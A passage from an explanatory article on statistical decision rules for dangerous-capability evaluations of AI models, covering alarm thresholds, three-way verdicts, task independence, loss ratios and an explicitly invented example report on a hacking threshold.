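| Alarm if the best selection score reaches | Selection tasks | Alarm if all are at 30% | Alarm if one is at 45% |
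|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50 | 83% | 96% |
| 44% | 50 | 40% | 76% |
| 48% | 50 | 11% | 45% |
| 40% | 200 | 3% | 93% |

On fifty tasks, an alarm set at 40% catches nearly every crossing, but it goes off almost as often when there is none, so the evaluator learns little from it except that she should run the confirmation test. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because it is about five times as likely when the model is below the threshold than when it is above. Such a sensitive alarm is reasonable if she has enough fresh tasks to follow it up nearly every time. With 200 selection tasks, both an alarm and its absence are informative.

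### Three possible verdicts

A rule with only two verdicts forces the evaluator to call weak evidence either a crossing or a clean result. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, use three when they test whether the object detector of an automated vehicle stays within an error limit in new conditions, such as rain. The limit is met if the whole confidence interval is below it, exceeded if the whole interval is above it, and otherwise the result is "not determined". For a danger threshold of 40%, the rule becomes:

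- Crossed: at least one configuration has a lower bound above 40% on fresh tasks, corrected for the number of configurations in the confirmation test.
- Not crossed: every configuration tried has an upper bound below 40% minus the safety margin, and the same search has usually succeeded on models known to have the ability.
- Undetermined: everything else.

Patel and Jung divide the permitted error equally between the two definite verdicts. If a miss is much worse than a false alarm, the evaluator can divide it unequally. For a single configuration on 200 fresh tasks, with no safety margin, this moves the limits as follows:

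| | 5% error for each verdict | 10% for "crossed", 1% for "not crossed" |
|---|---|---|
| "Not crossed" at a score of | 34% or less | 31.5% or less |
| "Crossed" at a score of | 46% or more | 45% or more |
| Chance of "crossed" at a true rate of 45% | 41% | 53% |
| Chance of "not crossed" at a true rate of 30% | 90% | 71% |

Tolerating a higher rate of false alarms than of missed crossings makes it easier to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold and harder to conclude that it has not. The range of scores that supports neither conclusion stays about as wide, and only testing on more tasks can narrow it.

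The bounds are valid only if the evaluator counts independent results. Patel and Jung first treated every frame of sensor data as independent and got a definite verdict in 168 of 240 cases. But frames from one drive closely resemble one another, and when Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, only 5 of the 240 verdicts were definite. Hacking tasks built from a few software projects raise the same problem.

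Ruling out a lower threshold takes more tasks, even when the model solves none of them. In that case, ruling out a true rate of $T$ with 95% confidence takes at least $\ln 0.05/\ln(1-T)$ independent tasks, which is 6 for a threshold of 40%, 29 for 10% and 299 for 1%. A threshold of 1% could make sense for attacks that an intruder can easily repeat until one works.

The evaluator should also fix the rule before she sees any results. In *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning*, İşcan (2026) did this for software that approves the settings of industrial sensors. He set a limit of 5% wrong approvals before anyone wrote the test tasks, and applied it once. There were no wrong approvals among 83, which gives an upper bound of 3.5% on the error rate. Later, outside the benchmark, there was one among 146. That is compatible with a rate under 5%, but it shows why a test that finds no errors should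 be reported with an upper bound instead of a claim that the error never happens.

### Safeguards while the verdict is undetermined

With realistic numbers of tasks, many verdicts will be undetermined, so the rule has to cover them. Patel and Jung caution that an undetermined verdict supports no conclusion and can hide an exceeded limit. If it left the safeguards unchanged, developers would also have a reason to run small tests. For a scaffold with a true rate of 45%, a test on fifty fresh tasks proves a crossing only 13% of the time, so a developer could avoid the promised safeguards 87% of the time by testing no further. If an undetermined verdict triggers the safeguards, the same developer has a reason to pay for more tasks.

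The disagreement is partly about who bears the burden of proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety* contrasts Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, with Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety, as is common in other high-risk industries. If the evidence doesn't settle whether a model is dangerous, its developer can proceed under Righetti's assumption but must wait under Miotti and Wasil's approach.

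Comparing the losses from each kind of error can settle some cases even if the dispute remains unresolved. Kaur derives the evidence needed for deployment from the ratio $L$ between the loss from a miss and the loss from a false alarm. The expected losses are equal when the probability of a crossing is $1/(1+L)$. If a miss is twenty times as bad, safeguards are worthwhile whenever that probability is above 4.8%. In the earlier example, one failed search left it at 9.5%, so the safeguards should stay on. A second, fully independent failed search would lower it to about 1%. The ratio is a judgement about harm that cannot be measured by a test, and it may differ between safeguards because restricting access for a month is a much smaller loss than abandoning a model.

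An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* similarly combined action with further testing. While upgrading a model to the company's ASL-3 safeguards, staff would run a follow-up assessment to check that it did not need even stronger ones. Without the upgrade, the policy allowed deployment under the existing safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model with an undetermined result would not clearly meet that condition, although the phrase does not specify a distance.

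### An example report

A report can fit everything readers need to apply the rule into about a page. Kaur proposes a detailed template for negative results. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one yes/no harm rate given with both an exact count of harmful results and an exact total. The following invented report continues the running example.

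| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can a skilled intruder find a configuration that solves more than 40% of tasks of this kind? |
| Configurations tried | 20: ten scaffolds listed in advance and ten variants |
| Search rule | Test the ten scaffolds, read the failures of the best two, write five variants of each, then rank all 20 by score |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 20 configurations whatever the scores; run each held-out task once per configuration, with no early looks |
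| Budget | 1,000 runs on 50 selection tasks and 600 runs on 200 held-out tasks; one attempt per task, up to 2 million tokens; two engineers for three weeks |
| Selection scores | A 42%, B 40%, C 38%; the other 17 scored 36% or less |
| Shortlist | The top three, a number fixed in advance |
| Held-out scores | A 62 of 200 (31%), B 89 of 200 (44.5%), C 61 of 200 (30.5%) |
| Permitted errors | 5% for a false "crossed", half of it for this test and half for a follow-up; 5% for a false "not crossed" |
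| Bounds on true rates | B 36% to 51%; A at most 37%; C at most 36% |
| Safety margin | 5 points, for untried configurations |
| Positive control | The same search found the ability in 3 of 3 known-capable models, so its detection rate is at least 37% with 95% confidence |
| Untested space | Fine-tuning, teams of agents, repeated attempts, larger token budgets |
| Verdict | Undetermined |
| Action | Apply the stronger safeguards now; test B alone on 760 new tasks within six weeks |

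A, the winner of the search, scored 11 points lower on fresh tasks, and its result alone would have suggested that the model was below the threshold. B scored above 40%, but this doesn't establish that the threshold was crossed, because B was the best of three and its corrected lower bound is only 36%. The model can't be declared below the threshold either, because B's upper bound is 51% and the 17 scaffolds outside the shortlist have upper bounds of up to 49% from the selection tasks. The follow-up needs 760 tasks instead of 600 because it may use only half of the permitted error. If B solves at least 332 of them (43.7%), the verdict changes to "crossed".
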